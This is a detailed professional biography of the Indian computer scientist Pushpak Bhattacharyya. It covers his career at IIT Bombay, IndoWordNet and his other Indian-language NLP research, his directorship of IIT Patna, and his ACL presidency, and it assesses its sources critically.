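# Pushpak Bhattacharyya (1962–2025): a professional biography

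## Education, posts and honours

Pushpak Bhattacharyya (3 July 1962 – 5 October 2025) was an Indian computer scientist who worked on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that makes computers analyse, translate and produce human language. He spent most of his working life at IIT Bombay, one of the Indian Institutes of Technology, a group of public engineering universities funded by India's central government. He also directed IIT Patna, a younger institute in the group. In 2016 he was president of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main international scholarly society for NLP.

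Bhattacharyya is important mainly for his work on Indian languages. Many of them are low-resource languages, with little digital text or annotated data for training systems, so methods that work well for English often work badly for them. At IIT Bombay he led the Centre for Indian Language Technology (CFILT), and with groups elsewhere in the country he built IndoWordNet, a linked dictionary of word meanings covering about 20 Indian languages. In *Prof. Pushpak Bhattacharya*, a memorial lecture for his former doctoral supervisor, Kunchukuttan (2025) described the research as an attempt to make language technology work for every Indian language, including those with hardly any data.

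Kunchukuttan credited R. M. K. Sinha, Rajeev Sangal and Vineet Chaitanya at IIT Kanpur with exploring many of the same questions before Bhattacharyya, when programmers still wrote a system's linguistic rules by hand. By this account, Bhattacharyya extended those questions into the era of machine learning. According to ACL's *In Memory of Professor Pushpak Bhattacharyya*, his work laid foundations for NLP in India, particularly in machine translation and computing meaning for languages with few resources. Both texts are tributes by people who knew him or had worked with him, so they are stronger evidence of how colleagues regarded him than of how well his systems performed.

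His surname appears both as Bhattacharyya, the usual form on his papers, and as Bhattacharya. Several profiles written during his lifetime are still online and describe him in the present tense. The Indian National Academy of Engineering's directory page, *Expert Profile View*, still lists him as director of IIT Patna, a post he left years before he died.

### Education and visiting posts

Bhattacharyya received a B.Tech from IIT Kharagpur in 1984, an M.Tech from IIT Kanpur in 1986 and a PhD in computer science from IIT Bombay in 1994. O'Reilly's *About the Author* note for his textbook *Machine Translation* lists the same three institutions without years. His entry in IIT Kanpur's *Obituary News* confirms the date and subject of the master's degree. The years for the other two degrees are the ones biographies usually give.

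He worked during the eight years between his last two degrees. After Kanpur he spent a year as a research and development engineer at Wipro, an Indian computer company, and then another as a scientist at the Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, a government defence laboratory. By 1990 at the latest he was on the staff of IIT Bombay, and he finished his doctorate there while teaching. His obituarists did not record the subject of his thesis. At some point during his PhD he was also a visiting scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

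Bhattacharyya kept his post in Bombay during his later visits, and none of the dated ones lasted longer than a summer. He was a visiting professor at Stanford University in the summer of 2004, and an invited professor at Université Joseph Fourier in Grenoble, France, in the summers of 2005, 2009 and 2011. The Grenoble visits were the closest to his own subject, because his hosts included a machine translation research group. He was also a distinguished lecturer at the University of Houston in Texas, but the note to his textbook doesn't give the year.

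### Posts

Sources differ on whether Bhattacharyya joined IIT Bombay in 1988 or 1990. Kunchukuttan counted 37 years on the faculty, starting in 1988. Bhattacharyya's entry in the INAE directory, for which members supply their own information, lists him as an assistant professor from 1990. The note to his textbook gives him 25 years of teaching and research at the institute, which fits the later date better. But the directory entry also has him leaving the defence laboratory in 1988 and lists nothing between then and 1990. He may have spent those two years in a more junior teaching post or as a research student, and either would explain both dates.

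| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 1986–87 | Research and development engineer, Wipro Information Technology |
| 1987–88 | Scientist, Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics |
| 1988 | Joined IIT Bombay, by the usual account |
| 1990–95 | Assistant professor, IIT Bombay |
| 1996–2001 | Associate professor, IIT Bombay |
| 2002–25 | Professor of computer science and engineering, IIT Bombay |
| 2015–20 | Director, IIT Patna (2021 in some biographies) |
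| 2016 | President, ACL |
| 2021–22 | President, NLP Association of India |
| 2025 | Chairman of the Reserve Bank of India committee that reported on responsible AI in finance |

Bhattacharyya remained a professor at IIT Bombay while he was director of IIT Patna, so some documents from those years place him at one institute and others at the other. He was also president of the ACL during his time as director. INAE's *Obituary Prof Pushpak Bhattacharyya* gives his term as 2016–17, but the ACL calls him its 2016 president and is the better authority on its own officers.

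IIT Bombay's *Activity Report 2021-2022* (2022) lists several smaller posts he took on after Patna. He led the Indian NLP association and in December 2021 was general chair of ICON, the field's main national conference. That year he also became an editor of the *Journal of Natural Language Engineering* and the professor in charge of IIT Bombay's joint academy with Monash University in Australia. CERN's short conference biography, *Bhattacharyya, Pushpak*, also lists an editorship at *AI Magazine*.

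### The two named chairs

Bhattacharyya held, at different times, two chairs named after donors. Biographies often mention one of them, but not always the same one.

A named chair at IIT Bombay is an honour that a professor holds in addition to an ordinary post. According to the institute's *Fund Utilization Report 2019 20* (2022), a donor endowed a chair with 12.5 million rupees (1.25 crore), and the interest paid for an honorarium of up to 30,000 rupees a month and incidental expenses. The institute continued to pay the professor's salary, housing and medical benefits. The donor chose the chair's name and could also specify its broad field. In 2019–20 the institute had 81 chair professors, of whom 31 held donor-named chairs and 50 held the institute's own. The price of a chair professorship has since risen to 25 million rupees, according to IIT Bombay's appeal to donors, *A Distinction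 Earned. A Legacy Endowed*.

Bhattacharyya's first named chair was the Vijay and Sita Vashee chair, which he held from about 2014 to 2016. The note to his textbook mentions this chair, and some online biographies still list only that one. His second was the Major Bhagat Singh Rekhi chair, named in memory of the father of Kanwal Rekhi, an IIT Bombay graduate and donor. The CERN biography lists Rekhi as his current chair and Vashee as a former one. He held the Rekhi chair by 2021–22, when IIT Bombay listed the Vashee chair separately.

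In that year's report, Bhattacharyya wrote that the Rekhi chair had helped his research and development "significantly". He gave no details, and he was writing for donors in a space the institute sets aside for thanks. The same report lists two government translation projects under consortia that IIT Bombay led, worth about 100 million and 150 million rupees. By comparison, the interest on a standard endowment could have paid for only a small part of his laboratory's work. The chairs are better read as a sign of his standing within the institute.

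### Fellowships and awards

The INAE obituary and Underline's *Pushpak Bhattacharyya*, a speaker's biography on a conference-video site, list most of his honours and name the awarding bodies, but give few of the years. Kunchukuttan dated two of the honours, the Manthan Award and the H. H. Mathur award.

| Honour | Year | Awarding body | Given for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellow of the academy | 2015 | Indian National Academy of Engineering | Distinction in engineering |
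| Abdul Kalam Technology Innovation National Fellowship | 2019–20 round | INAE and the Science and Engineering Research Board | A proposal for a radiology reporting system |
| Manthan Award | 2009 | India's Ministry of Information Technology | Digital technology of public use |
| H. H. Mathur award | 2021 | IIT Bombay | Excellence in applied sciences |
| P. K. Patwardhan award | Undated | IIT Bombay | Technology development |
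| VNMM award | Undated | IIT Roorkee | Technology development |
| Eminent Engineer Award | Undated | Institution of Engineers (India) | Professional standing as an engineer |
| Distinguished Alumnus Award | Undated | IIT Kharagpur | Achievement by a former student |
| Tech 100 list | 2025 | *MIT Sloan Management Review India* | Prominence in Indian technology |

These honours carry different weight because different people chose the recipients. The academy's existing fellows, all engineers, judged his record and elected him in the section for computer engineering and information technology. Only the presidency of the ACL, for which the society's members vote, is comparable. Bhattacharyya was a fellow of the Indian National Academy of Engineering, but several short biographies, including Underline's, shorten its name to "National Academy of Engineering", which is also the name of the American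 academy.

The Abdul Kalam fellowship was closer to a research grant than to an elected fellowship. INAE and the Science and Engineering Research Board, a government funding body, set it up in 2017 to help engineers turn research into prototypes, patents and products. Seven people received it in Bhattacharyya's round. Each got 25,000 rupees a month on top of normal income and 1.5 million rupees a year for research, and the host institution got a further 100,000 rupees a year, according to the Department of Science & Technology's *Seven scientists awarded Abdul Kalam Technology Innovation National Fellowship for 2019-2020*.

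His winning proposal was for a system called Shushrut. INAE's *Recipients of Abdul Kalam Technology Innovation National Fellowship* says Shushrut was to use speech recognition and NLP to take over much of the work of writing up scans, so that radiologists in India could concentrate on diagnosis. It places him at IIT Bombay, while the government's announcement places him at IIT Patna. The selectors' decision is a reason to think the plan was promising and that he seemed able to carry it out, but it doesn't show whether radiologists ended up with a tool they could use.

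Most of the remaining awards are institutional prizes. IIT Bombay gives the Prof. H. H. Mathur Award for Excellence in Applied Sciences every year, along with a matching award for pure sciences, using money from a donor, Rakesh Mathur. It gives the Patwardhan award to its staff for developing technology, and presents it on Teachers' Day with its teaching prizes. IIT Bombay chose the winners of both awards from its own professors, just as IIT Kharagpur chose from its own graduates. Those groups are strong enough to make the competition real, but the judges had an interest in the result.

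The VNMM and Eminent Engineer awards are a little more independent. The first came from IIT Roorkee, where Bhattacharyya had neither studied nor taught, and the second from the Institution of Engineers, a professional body covering every branch of engineering. The Manthan Award came from the ministry responsible for information technology, and the government was also a major funder of Indian-language research in that field.

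The Tech 100 list comes from *MIT Sloan Management Review India*, a management magazine, and inclusion did not involve any scientific assessment by MIT. IIT Bombay described the list as a mixture of company technology chiefs, public-sector technology leaders and academics. Bhattacharyya's inclusion in 2025 is a fair sign that he had become well known outside universities, but it has little bearing on the quality of his research. The listing was among the last honours he received. The institute's alumni office featured him in its October 2025 newsletter and published IIT Bombay's *In Memoriam* soon afterwards.

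## Research and teaching at IIT Bombay

India's 2001 census counted 122 major languages, 29 of them with more than a million native speakers (Kanojia, Patel and Bhattacharyya, 2022, *Indian Language Wordnets and their Linkages with Princeton WordNet*). Hiring experts to annotate text in each language would have cost too much, so Bhattacharyya looked for ways to make the same work serve several languages. He asked how far knowledge of grammar could make up for missing data, and how a language with more data could help a related one with less.

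The main account of this research is the memorial lecture by his former student Kunchukuttan. The original papers are better evidence of how well the methods worked, because readers can check the scores in them.

### The laboratory

Bhattacharyya believed that a few excellent people working alone could not keep a research centre going. He built CFILT as a larger group in which linguists worked alongside engineers and students who were new to the field. The centre kept its own library and an archive of past research, and students had to leave behind documented code, scripts and data. Kunchukuttan found little-used collections of translations in that archive and used them to build translation systems for 100 language pairs. CFILT has put 16 repositories of code and data online.

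Bhattacharyya worked with other institutes on projects that were too large for one university. These covered translation from English into Indian languages, translation between Indian languages, and cross-lingual search, in which a query in one language finds documents in another. An official project list, *Human-Centred Computing Division*, lists IIT Bombay under the second phase of the search project, which began in 2011 and covered nine languages.

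### IndoWordNet

A wordnet is a dictionary arranged by meaning. Its basic unit is the synset, a set of words that share one meaning. The other words in a synset make clear which sense of a word is meant. Bhattacharyya (2010), in *IndoWordnet*, gave the example of the English word "bank", which has one meaning in a set with "rely" and "depend" and another in a set with "embankment". Links between synsets record different kinds of relations, such as that a root is part of a tree, or that the leaf of a particular tree is a kind of leaf.

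Princeton University built the first wordnet, for English. CFILT began a Hindi one in 2000 and made it free for research in 2006. Its lexicographers compiled it from the meanings listed in existing dictionaries, which was slow. For the other languages Bhattacharyya chose the expansion approach, which starts from a finished wordnet:

1. Lexicographers wrote a Hindi synset with a definition and an example sentence.
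2. They linked it to other Hindi synsets and gave it an identification number.
3. A lexicographer in another language studied the meaning and listed that language's own words for it under the same number, with the most common first.
4. The new synset inherited the links between meanings that the Hindi team had already made.

The synset for "tree" shows the procedure. The Hindi set has ten words, including *peR*, *vriksh*, *taru* and *taruvar*. The Marathi lexicographers removed five, including *peR*, the first in the list, and put a Marathi word, *jhaaR*, at the head. They wrote a Marathi definition and a new example sentence about an exhausted woman sitting in a tree's shade. They didn't need to record that a root is part of a tree, because that link carried over from the Hindi synset.

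Kunchukuttan credited Bhattacharyya with pioneering the expansion approach, but Bhattacharyya traced it to EuroWordNet, an earlier group of linked wordnets for European languages. His contribution was to organise its use across three Indian language families, with Hindi instead of English as the common reference. IIT Bombay built the Hindi, Marathi and Sanskrit wordnets, and institutes from Kashmir to Tamil Nadu built most of the others.

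Expansion carries over links between meanings, but not links between particular words, such as those between opposites. Lexicographers had to make the word links again for each language, according to *Creation of lexical relations for indoWordNet* (2014).

The method also fails when the second language lacks a concept or divides it differently. Sanskrit has no word of its own for tea, so the lexicographers borrowed words from modern languages. Hindi has one word, *bhatiijaa*, for a brother's son, but Telugu distinguishes an elder brother's son from a younger brother's. The Telugu team put both terms in one synset, which kept the link to Hindi but broke a project rule that the main words in a synset should be interchangeable in a sentence. Many Telugu lexicographers also knew English better than Hindi and consulted both wordnets, which sometimes disagreed.

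Bhattacharyya dealt with concepts specific to one language by reserving blocks of identification numbers for them. Numbers up to 50,000 were for shared concepts, the next 10,000 for Marathi, the 10,000 after that for Konkani, and so on. To limit the problem at the start, his group sorted about 32,000 Hindi synsets by how widely people used the concepts and chose 2,000 for every team to do first.

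The wordnets grew quickly after that. The table compares Bhattacharyya's count for March 2010 with the later release that Kanojia and colleagues described.

| Language | Synsets, March 2010 | Synsets, later release |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 33,900 | 40,371 |
| Bengali | 8,679 | 36,346 |
| Gujarati | 970 | 35,599 |
| Punjabi | Not started | 32,364 |
| Marathi | 9,739 | 32,226 |
| Tamil | 4,750 | 25,419 |
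| Nepali | 5,802 | 11,713 |

The later release covered 18 languages, with an average of about 28,000 synsets each, compared with 117,659 in Princeton's English wordnet. Lexicographers had linked 25,895 Hindi synsets to English ones, but about a third of those links were only to a broader English concept. For example, Hindi has separate synsets for a father's elder and younger brothers, and both link to the English "uncle".

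### Reusing Hindi data in other languages

Bhattacharyya wanted the linked dictionary mainly for word sense disambiguation, the task of deciding which of a word's meanings is intended in a sentence. Programs for this were usually trained on real text in which people had marked the correct sense of thousands of words. *Projecting Parameters for Multilingual Word Sense Disambiguation* (Khapra, Shah and colleagues, 2009), which Bhattacharyya co-wrote, tested whether marked Hindi text could be used to train programs for Marathi, Bengali and Tamil.

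The Marathi word *saagar* can mean "sea" or "abundance". In Hindi, the dictionary links the first meaning to *samudra* and the second to *saagar*. The program can therefore estimate how often the Marathi word means "sea" by counting Hindi words, where N is the number of times a word occurs in a given sense:

P(sea | Marathi *saagar*) ≈ N(*samudra*, sea) / (N(*samudra*, sea) + N(*saagar*, abundance))

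The estimate for "sea" in text about tourism was 100%, the same as in marked Marathi text. The program combined such estimates with how often two meanings occurred near each other and how close they were in the wordnet. It dealt first with words that had only one meaning, then used those to help decide the more ambiguous ones.

The next table gives F-scores, which combine the share of a program's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. The last column is for a program that always picks the first sense the wordnet lists for a word.

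| Test | Trained on the language itself | Reusing Hindi data | First sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marathi, tourism | 80.9 | 71.9 | 58.1 |
| Bengali, tourism | 79.9 | 79.8 | 52.3 |
| Tamil, tourism | 88.8 | 78.8 | 65.6 |
| Marathi, health | 82.7 | 71.6 | 60.3 |

Reusing Hindi data lowered scores by about ten points in Marathi and Tamil but hardly at all in Bengali. Closeness to Hindi can't fully explain the difference, since Marathi is closely related to Hindi and Tamil belongs to another family. Bengali had the smallest amount of annotated text, so training on it may have helped less.

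These scores support the method better than the paper's direct comparison of sense frequencies does. Khapra and colleagues reported a rank correlation of 0.299 between the Hindi-based and Marathi frequencies and called the similarity high, but statisticians would normally call that weak. The method saved the cost of marking text, but it still needed text on the same subject in both languages and a dictionary that took lexicographers years to build, with individual words linked by hand.

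### The English–Hindi parallel corpus

A parallel corpus is a collection of texts matched with their translations, usually sentence by sentence. Translation systems were trained mainly on such collections before large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. *The IIT Bombay English-Hindi Parallel Corpus* (Kunchukuttan, Mehta and Bhattacharyya, 2017) describes a corpus of 1,492,827 matched segments, about 694,000 of which had not been public before.

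The new material came from government websites, official glossaries, court judgments and CFILT's own work. A quarter of it, 175,175 entries, came from the linked Hindi and English wordnets. Students on a graduate NLP course translated some of the judgments as a class project. The largest new source, with 227,123 segments, was a set of documents that a program had matched. The team checked 300 of those pairs by hand and found 88.6% correct.

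The corpus held less ordinary prose than the total suggests, because about a third of its segments were dictionary entries and text from two software projects, GNOME and KDE. The first translation systems trained on it were also weak. The better of the two scored 12.23 into Hindi and 14.49 into English on BLEU, a 0–100 measure of how closely a system's wording matches a human translation.

The corpus was more valuable as a shared resource. Anyone could use it free for non-commercial research, and a workshop on Asian translation used it for its 2016 and 2017 competitions. *PMIndia* (2020), which introduced a separate collection for 13 Indian languages, described the earlier corpus as the largest known parallel corpus for any South Asian language. *CorIL* (2025) cited it alongside Samanantar, a newer collection covering 11 Indian languages.

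LLMs have since made collections of this kind less central. They learn mostly from ordinary text, can translate between languages without a separate system for each pair, and choose word senses from context. In December 2025 Kunchukuttan said that Indian languages now needed other kinds of data, such as instructions, conversations and examples of reasoning. He still considered transferring knowledge from English to Indian languages an unsolved problem.

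### Sarcasm

Bhattacharyya studied sarcasm in English with his doctoral student Aditya Joshi. Programs that judge whether a text is positive or negative often take sarcastic praise literally, so they looked for sarcasm in clashes of sentiment within the text. Joshi, Sharma and Bhattacharyya (2015) distinguished two kinds of clash in *Harnessing Context Incongruity for Sarcasm Detection*. "I love being ignored" has an explicit clash between a positive word, "love", and a negative one, "ignored". The clash is implicit when a writer claims to love a paper so much that he made a doggy bag out of it, since no single word is negative.

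For explicit clashes, the program counted how often positive and negative words followed each other and how long each run was. For implicit ones, it used 281 phrases it had extracted from 4,000 tweets. It combined these counts with more common clues such as individual words, capital letters and emoticons.

The paper reported F-scores, here on a scale from 0 to 1, for three sets of text:

- On 5,208 tweets that their authors had labelled with hashtags, the score rose from 0.842 with individual words alone to 0.888 with all the clues.
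- On about 1,500 forum posts, it rose from 0.568 to 0.640.
- On 2,278 tweets that earlier researchers had labelled by hand, the program apparently scored 0.61, against 0.51 for the best earlier result. The paper's caption names the hashtag tweets, but the score doesn't match the other results for that set.

The first two improvements are less impressive than they look. Four-fifths of the hashtag tweets were sarcastic, so a program that called every tweet sarcastic would have scored 0.889. Half of the forum posts were sarcastic, so doing the same there would have scored 0.667, higher than the real program. The hand-labelled tweets are a better test, because only 22% were sarcastic and calling them all sarcastic would have scored 0.36. The program had a real advantage on these tweets, though the comparison is inexact because some of the original tweets were no longer available.

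Joshi and colleagues acknowledged that the program missed sarcasm that depends on facts outside the text. For example, "Wow! You are so punctual" is sarcastic only if the person was late. *Detecting Sarcasm Using Different Forms Of Incongruity* (Joshi, 2017) described later programs that also used the author's past writing and the surrounding conversation. A 2024 survey, *Was that Sarcasm?*, still puts the 2015 paper first in its list of approaches.

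Researchers now seldom need to design such clues by hand. In *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (2025), GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, classified 70–77% of texts correctly on three datasets. The researchers got better results by having the model analyse parts of the problem separately and then calculating the difference between its answers. This is close to the 2015 idea of measuring a clash. According to *RAM-SD* (2026), LLMs perform best but remain sensitive to prompt wording and weak on cultural nuance.

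Small trained models can still outperform LLMs on mixed Indian-language text. In *Small Wins Big*, Majumder and Sen (2026) tested models on headlines that combined Hindi and English. Their trained model reached 84% accuracy, while the best of four open LLMs reached 62%. But the trained model had an advantage because the training and test headlines came from the same two websites, one satirical and one not. The comparison also left out the strongest commercial LLMs.

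### Papers published after his death

Several papers listing Bhattacharyya as an author came out in 2026, after his death. One of them, *Assessing and Improving Punctuation Robustness in English-Marathi Machine Translation* (Shejole, Deoghare and Bhattacharyya, 2026), examined what happens when the English source lacks punctuation. Given "Police say suspect confessed lawyer denies claim", IndicTrans2, a standard translation model, left out the confession. With a comma after "confessed", it translated the sentence correctly.

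The researchers collected 54 such sentences, mostly from a guide to punctuation, and two native Marathi speakers translated the intended meanings. The researchers then tried two remedies. In one, a program restored the punctuation before IndicTrans2 translated the sentence. In the other, they trained IndicTrans2 further on unpunctuated text. The table shows each remedy's best BLEU result, along with COMET, a measure designed to predict how people would rate a translation.

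| System | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|
| IndicTrans2, no changes | 21.72 | 0.739 |
| IndicTrans2 after punctuation repair | 25.12 | 0.760 |
| IndicTrans2 with further training | 24.66 | 0.742 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, an LLM | 23.41 | 0.759 |
| GPT-5-mini, an LLM | 18.69 | 0.742 |
| IndicTrans2 given correct punctuation | 26.20 | 0.761 |

Shejole and colleagues concluded that LLMs were less robust than the methods made for the task. The BLEU scores support this, but on COMET DeepSeek almost tied with the best method. The researchers didn't report how the two LLMs in the table did on the same sentences with correct punctuation, so GPT-5-mini's low BLEU score could reflect weaker Marathi in general instead of trouble with missing commas. Small differences also mean little with only 54 sentences.

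Each remedy also lowered IndicTrans2's score on a general test, from 21.01 BLEU to about 17. The study provides good evidence that missing punctuation can ruin a translation, but much weaker evidence about LLMs as a whole.

Another posthumous paper, *SrcMix* (Kumar, Jyothi and Bhattacharyya, 2026), returned to using related languages to improve translation. The researchers trained translation models on a mixture of related source languages and a single target language. For translation from widely used languages into ones with extremely little data, this scored 5 BLEU points higher than mixing the target languages. They also released the first translation dataset for Angika, a language of eastern India.

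### Students and books

Bhattacharyya supervised about 60 PhD students and more than 250 master's students, by Kunchukuttan's count. INAE put the total at more than 300, including undergraduate projects, and credited him with over 350 research papers. The two student counts are roughly consistent, though neither source listed the students' names.

As a teacher, he spent a long time on basic ideas and would not move on until students understood them. The reading for his NLP course included Steven Pinker's *The Language Instinct*, a popular book that contains no algorithms. He let doctoral students choose subjects as different as essay grading, music and materials science. Kunchukuttan, who changed direction halfway through a PhD, remembered him as supportive but critical.

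He wrote textbooks on machine translation and on NLP. While he was writing *Machine Translation* (2015), he talked through earlier research with his students in long, loosely planned sessions. He co-wrote several other books with students, based on their doctoral research. They include *Investigations in Computational Sarcasm* (2018), with Joshi and Mark Carman, and a 2018 book with Abhijit Mishra on using readers' eye movements in NLP. He also wrote a book with Kunchukuttan on translation between related languages with little data.

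Some of his students went on to build a larger centre, AI4Bharat at IIT Madras, which develops open-source language technology for Indian languages. Deccan Herald named its leaders as Mitesh Khapra, Pratyush Kumar and Anoop Kunchukuttan. Khapra had been first author of the 2009 paper on word senses, and Kunchukuttan of the paper on the parallel corpus. In July 2022 the group became a permanent centre with a grant of 360 million rupees from Rohini and Nandan Nilekani's foundation, as IIT Madras (2022) announced.

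Kunchukuttan, one of AI4Bharat's founders, said that many of the founders came from CFILT and took their aims directly from Bhattacharyya. This is his own account, but the earlier papers confirm that two of the three leaders had worked with Bhattacharyya. AI4Bharat later influenced Bhattacharyya's research too, when he and his students tried to improve its IndicTrans2 model in the punctuation study.

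## Directing IIT Patna and presiding over the ACL

In the mid-2010s, Bhattacharyya took on two roles outside his laboratory. He served a full term as director of IIT Patna and one year as president of the ACL, which largely involved chairing a committee.

### The 2015 selection

An IIT director is the institute's academic and administrative head, usually on a five-year contract. The Ministry of Education's *Invitation of Applications for the post of Director, IIT Patna*, which closed in December 2025, asked for at least ten years as a professor and five years of administrative experience. A search committee considers applications along with nominations from eminent people. By law, the council that oversees all the IITs then appoints the director, with the prior approval of the President of India, who holds the office of Visitor to the institutes.

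The directorship of IIT Patna was vacant by December 2014. In a written answer to the Lok Sabha, *Vacant Posts of Heads* (2014), the education minister Smriti Irani said the director of IIT Kharagpur was in temporary charge. IIT Bhubaneswar and IIT Ropar had no permanent directors either. Irani said the vacancies were not harming the institutes and the government used "proper criteria" to choose their heads. For the IITs, the answer cited only the legal rule about the council and the Visitor.

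Search committees for the three posts had nearly agreed on names for Patna and Bhubaneswar but not for Ropar, according to India TV's *Govt. appoints three IIT directors, leaves out disputed names* (2015). The ministry then rejected the whole selection and called new interviews. Anil Kakodkar, a nuclear scientist who chaired IIT Bombay's board and sat on all three selection panels, resigned from the board in protest at the process. He later withdrew his resignation but stayed away from the new interviews.

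The interviews took place on Sunday 22 March 2015. Panels headed by Irani saw 36 candidates in six hours, an average of ten minutes each, according to Rediff's *Three new IIT directors chosen after 10-minute interviews* (2015), summarising a report in the Kolkata newspaper *The Telegraph*. Each candidate had five minutes to present and five to answer questions. Dheeraj Sanghi, a professor at IIT Kanpur, objected that a panel could choose someone in ten minutes only if it already knew them, so a strong candidate it did not know would have little chance.

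The ministry offered no real defence of the interviews. Irani told *The Telegraph*, "I am not giving you an interview." M. Anandakrishnan, who chaired IIT Kanpur and sat on one of the panels, said the selection was over and he did not want to start another controversy.

By 6 April the ministry had chosen Bhattacharyya for Patna, Sarit Kumar Das for Bhubaneswar and Rajeev Sekhar for Ropar, according to the news agency PTI's sources in Business Standard's *HRD clears names of 3 IIT directors* (2015). When President Pranab Mukherjee's approval became public on 16 April, Bhattacharyya still had Patna, but Das had moved to Ropar, R. V. Raja Kumar had Bhubaneswar and Sekhar was no longer on the list, according to Business Standard's *President clears names of 3 IIT directors* (2015).

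None of the reported criticism was about Bhattacharyya. Sanghi spoke before the ministry announced the names, and *The Telegraph* reported that nobody had questioned the appointees' competence. India TV reported that the final list also excluded the two candidates over whom Irani and Kakodkar had fallen out. But Sanghi's objection applies equally to Bhattacharyya's interview, because ten minutes was too short to examine his plans for the institute in depth. India TV did not name the first committee's favourite for Patna, so it is unclear whether that was also Bhattacharyya.

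### The term at IIT Patna

Bhattacharyya probably started within days of the announcement. Raja Kumar, appointed with him, took up his own post on 22 April, according to IIT Bhubaneswar's *Annual Report 2015-16*.

IIT Patna opened in 2008 and spent its first years in a converted polytechnic in the city. On 25 July 2015 Prime Minister Narendra Modi inaugurated its permanent campus, a 500-acre site at Bihta, 25 to 30 kilometres from Patna. Work on the site went back to 2011, and Bhattacharyya had been director for about three months, so he can have had little to do with building it. IIT Bhubaneswar, another of the institutes the government founded in 2008, moved most of its students to a new campus in the same month and also had a new director.

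In October 2017, about halfway through his term, the institute had 115 faculty members and 88 other staff, according to slides by IIT Patna (2017). It had 745 students on its main undergraduate degree, 175 on master's courses and 332 PhD students. There were about eleven students per faculty member, and more than a quarter of the students were doing doctoral research.

The number of undergraduate places shows growth over the whole term most clearly. The institute reported this number each year to the National Institutional Ranking Framework (NIRF), the government's ranking of universities and colleges. The table combines four of these reports: NIRF (2019), NIRF (2020), NIRF's *Data Submitted by Institution for India Rankings '2021'* (2021) and NIRF's *Data Submitted by Institution for India Rankings '2022'* (2022).

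| Academic year | Approved places on four-year courses |
|---|---|
| 2014–15 | 200 |
| 2015–16 | 200 |
| 2016–17 | 200 |
| 2017–18 | 225 |
| 2018–19 | 250 |
| 2019–20 | 361 |
| 2020–21 | 427 |

Undergraduate intake therefore more than doubled in four years. Approved places on engineering master's courses hardly changed, going from 185 in 2018–19 to 172 in 2019–20 and 196 in 2020–21.

The institute had permission to fill these places, and some may have stayed empty, though later graduation figures suggest that most were filled. Parthiban (2022), in *IIT Patna 9th Convocation 2022*, reported that the institute awarded 242 undergraduate degrees in December 2022. Most of those graduates would have started in 2018, when there were 250 places. The institute also awarded 102 PhDs at the same ceremony, many of them probably to students who had started under Bhattacharyya.

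The expansion depended on the central government as well as on him. The ministry funds the institute in full, so a director can't add hundreds of places without its support. The biggest increase came in the year the government introduced a quota for students from poorer families and had its institutions add places to make room for it. Other IITs expanded at the same time for the same reason.

Rankings are even harder to connect with one director. Srivastava (2021) reported in *TN Singh becomes new director of IIT Patna* that the institute rose five places to 21st among engineering institutions in the 2021 NIRF table. A year later it was 33rd, and its overall rank had slipped from 51st to 59th. An institute seldom gets that much better or worse in a year. Its position also depends on how other institutions do and on data from earlier years. The institute's return for the 2021 table, for instance,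 covered student intake only up to 2019–20. The 2021 ranking came out as Bhattacharyya's successor was arriving, but it partly reflected Bhattacharyya's years in charge.

The institute's NLP laboratory is better evidence of Bhattacharyya's own influence, because it was in his field and he had already built a similar lab, CFILT. Kunchukuttan called him the driving force behind the growth of IIT Patna's artificial intelligence, language processing and machine learning (AI-NLP-ML) lab, and said he mentored the group and helped make it an important centre for NLP research in India. Kunchukuttan's lecture included no figures for the lab's staff, funding or publications, so it is better evidence that Bhattacharyya cared about the lab and backed it than of how much the lab achieved.

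Biographies give either 2020 or 2021 as the end of his term, but 2020 has better support. A five-year contract from April 2015 would have run out in April 2020, and the ministry was looking for a replacement before then. The Ministry of Education's *Advertisement for the Appointment of the post of Director, IIT Bhubaneswar* (2019), which ran from 26 November 2019 to 15 January 2020, also covered Patna and Ropar, as one would expect if all three directors appointed in 2015 were due to finish together.

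But his permanent successor, the earth scientist T. N. Singh, took charge only on 10 September 2021, nearly a year and a half after the contract would have ended. Bhattacharyya may have stayed on for part of that time, which would explain the 2021 date. The director of another IIT may also have looked after Patna, as had happened in 2014. Bhattacharyya's regular term almost certainly ended in 2020, but exactly when he left office is uncertain.

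### President of the ACL

Under the society's constitution (ACL, 2000), ACL members elect a vice-president-elect, who becomes vice-president after a year and president a year after that, provided the executive committee confirms the succession. A nominating committee normally puts forward two candidates, members can add others, and the winner takes office on the following 1 January.

Bhattacharyya must therefore have won his election in 2013. He was vice-president-elect in 2014, vice-president in 2015 and president in 2016. One ACL report from the summer of 2016 mistakenly labels him "President, 2015". The conference proceedings, ACL (2016), list him on the 2015 committee after Chris Manning, the 2015 president. Kunchukuttan described Bhattacharyya as the first president based in India.

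The president chairs the executive committee and the annual business meeting, sets the committee's agenda with the secretary, and gives the after-dinner speech at the conference banquet. The committee as a whole, rather than the president, chooses conference sites and journal editors, sets fees, appoints other committees and approves regional chapters. Its members include the other officers, the heads of the existing chapters, the journal's editor and three people elected by the membership.

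A president also has influence before and after the presidential year. Under the ACL constitution, Bhattacharyya would have stayed on the executive committee as past president in 2017 and sat on the nominating committee from 2017 to 2019, chairing it in 2019.

### The search for a conference site

Bhattacharyya's best-documented work for the ACL came before he was president. According to the ACL's *Officer Duties*, the vice-president oversees the choice of site for the conference held the year after his or her presidency. For Bhattacharyya, this was the 2017 conference, due to take place in the Americas.

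As chair of the coordinating committee, Bhattacharyya (2014) set out the call for bids in *2014Q3 Reports*. The criteria included local support, cost, facilities and geographical balance. The three previous ACL conferences he listed for the region were all in the United States, in Columbus, Portland and Baltimore.

The following summer, Bhattacharyya (2015) told the executive committee in *2015Q3 Reports* that only two bids had arrived, from Calgary and Buenos Aires. The committee had almost ruled out Calgary because the local organisers wanted to form the conference's committees differently. Bhattacharyya was working to get a good bid from Argentina, where the organiser had a successful Swedish bid to use as a model. If that failed, the ACL's business manager, Priscilla Rasmussen, would try to hold the conference in Chicago or Toronto.

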